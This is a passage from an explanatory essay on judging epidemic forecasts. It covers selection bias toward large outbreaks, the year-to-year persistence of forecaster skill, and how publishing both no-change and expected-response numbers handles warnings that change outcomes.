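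Forecasts may also appear to underestimate outbreaks partly because researchers study the outbreaks that became large, such as COVID-19 and mpox. When outbreak sizes are heavy-tailed, a sensible median forecast will be too low for nearly every outbreak that becomes well known and too high for many of the others. The experts in Munday and colleagues' study, who were forecasting an outbreak that was already fading, tended to overestimate the number of affected zones. A fair test would need forecasts for every outbreak from its first week, including those that ended with 20 cases.

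Some people are more skilled at forecasting than others. Kokotajlo reports that in the geopolitical tournament of 2011 to 2015, about 70% of the top 2% of forecasters kept that status the following year, and forecasters' accuracy correlated at 0.65 from one year to the next. Those results come from hundreds of questions. Nobody has a comparable record for emergencies, so a forecaster who was right about one epidemic deserves only a little extra trust in the next.

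### Warnings that change the outcome

A common objection to scoring forecasts in an emergency is that a good warning may prevent what it predicts. If a forecast of 20,000 cases prompts a government response that limits the total to 5,000, the forecast gets a bad score even though it was useful.

The objection is sound for scenario projections, such as CDC's for poor isolation in June 2026, which nobody can fairly score unless the assumed conditions came about. McAndrew and Reich asked experts to predict cases in Georgia both if the state continued to loosen restrictions and if it did not. The state could follow only one of those courses, so nobody can score the prediction for the other.

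A forecaster can avoid most of the difficulty by publishing two numbers, one for what will happen if nothing changes and one for what will happen given the likely response. Officials deciding whether to act need the first. Bosse and colleagues point out that officials who see only the second may conclude that no action is needed, because that number already includes the effect of their acting. The second is the one to score. During the 2025 Ebola outbreak, CDC's *Scenario assessment* (2025) used published indicators to judge which of several scenarios the outbreak was following, and repeated this about every two weeks in September and October. Naming the indicators in advance makes it harder to claim afterwards that a failed forecast was a successful warning.

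Short-term forecasts are also less exposed to this problem, since a warning has little time to change the outcome. Warnings can explain why a forecast was too high, but not why British experts expected 30,000 deaths when 75,000 people died, or why forecasters in June 2026 expected only 1,442 Ebola cases by September.
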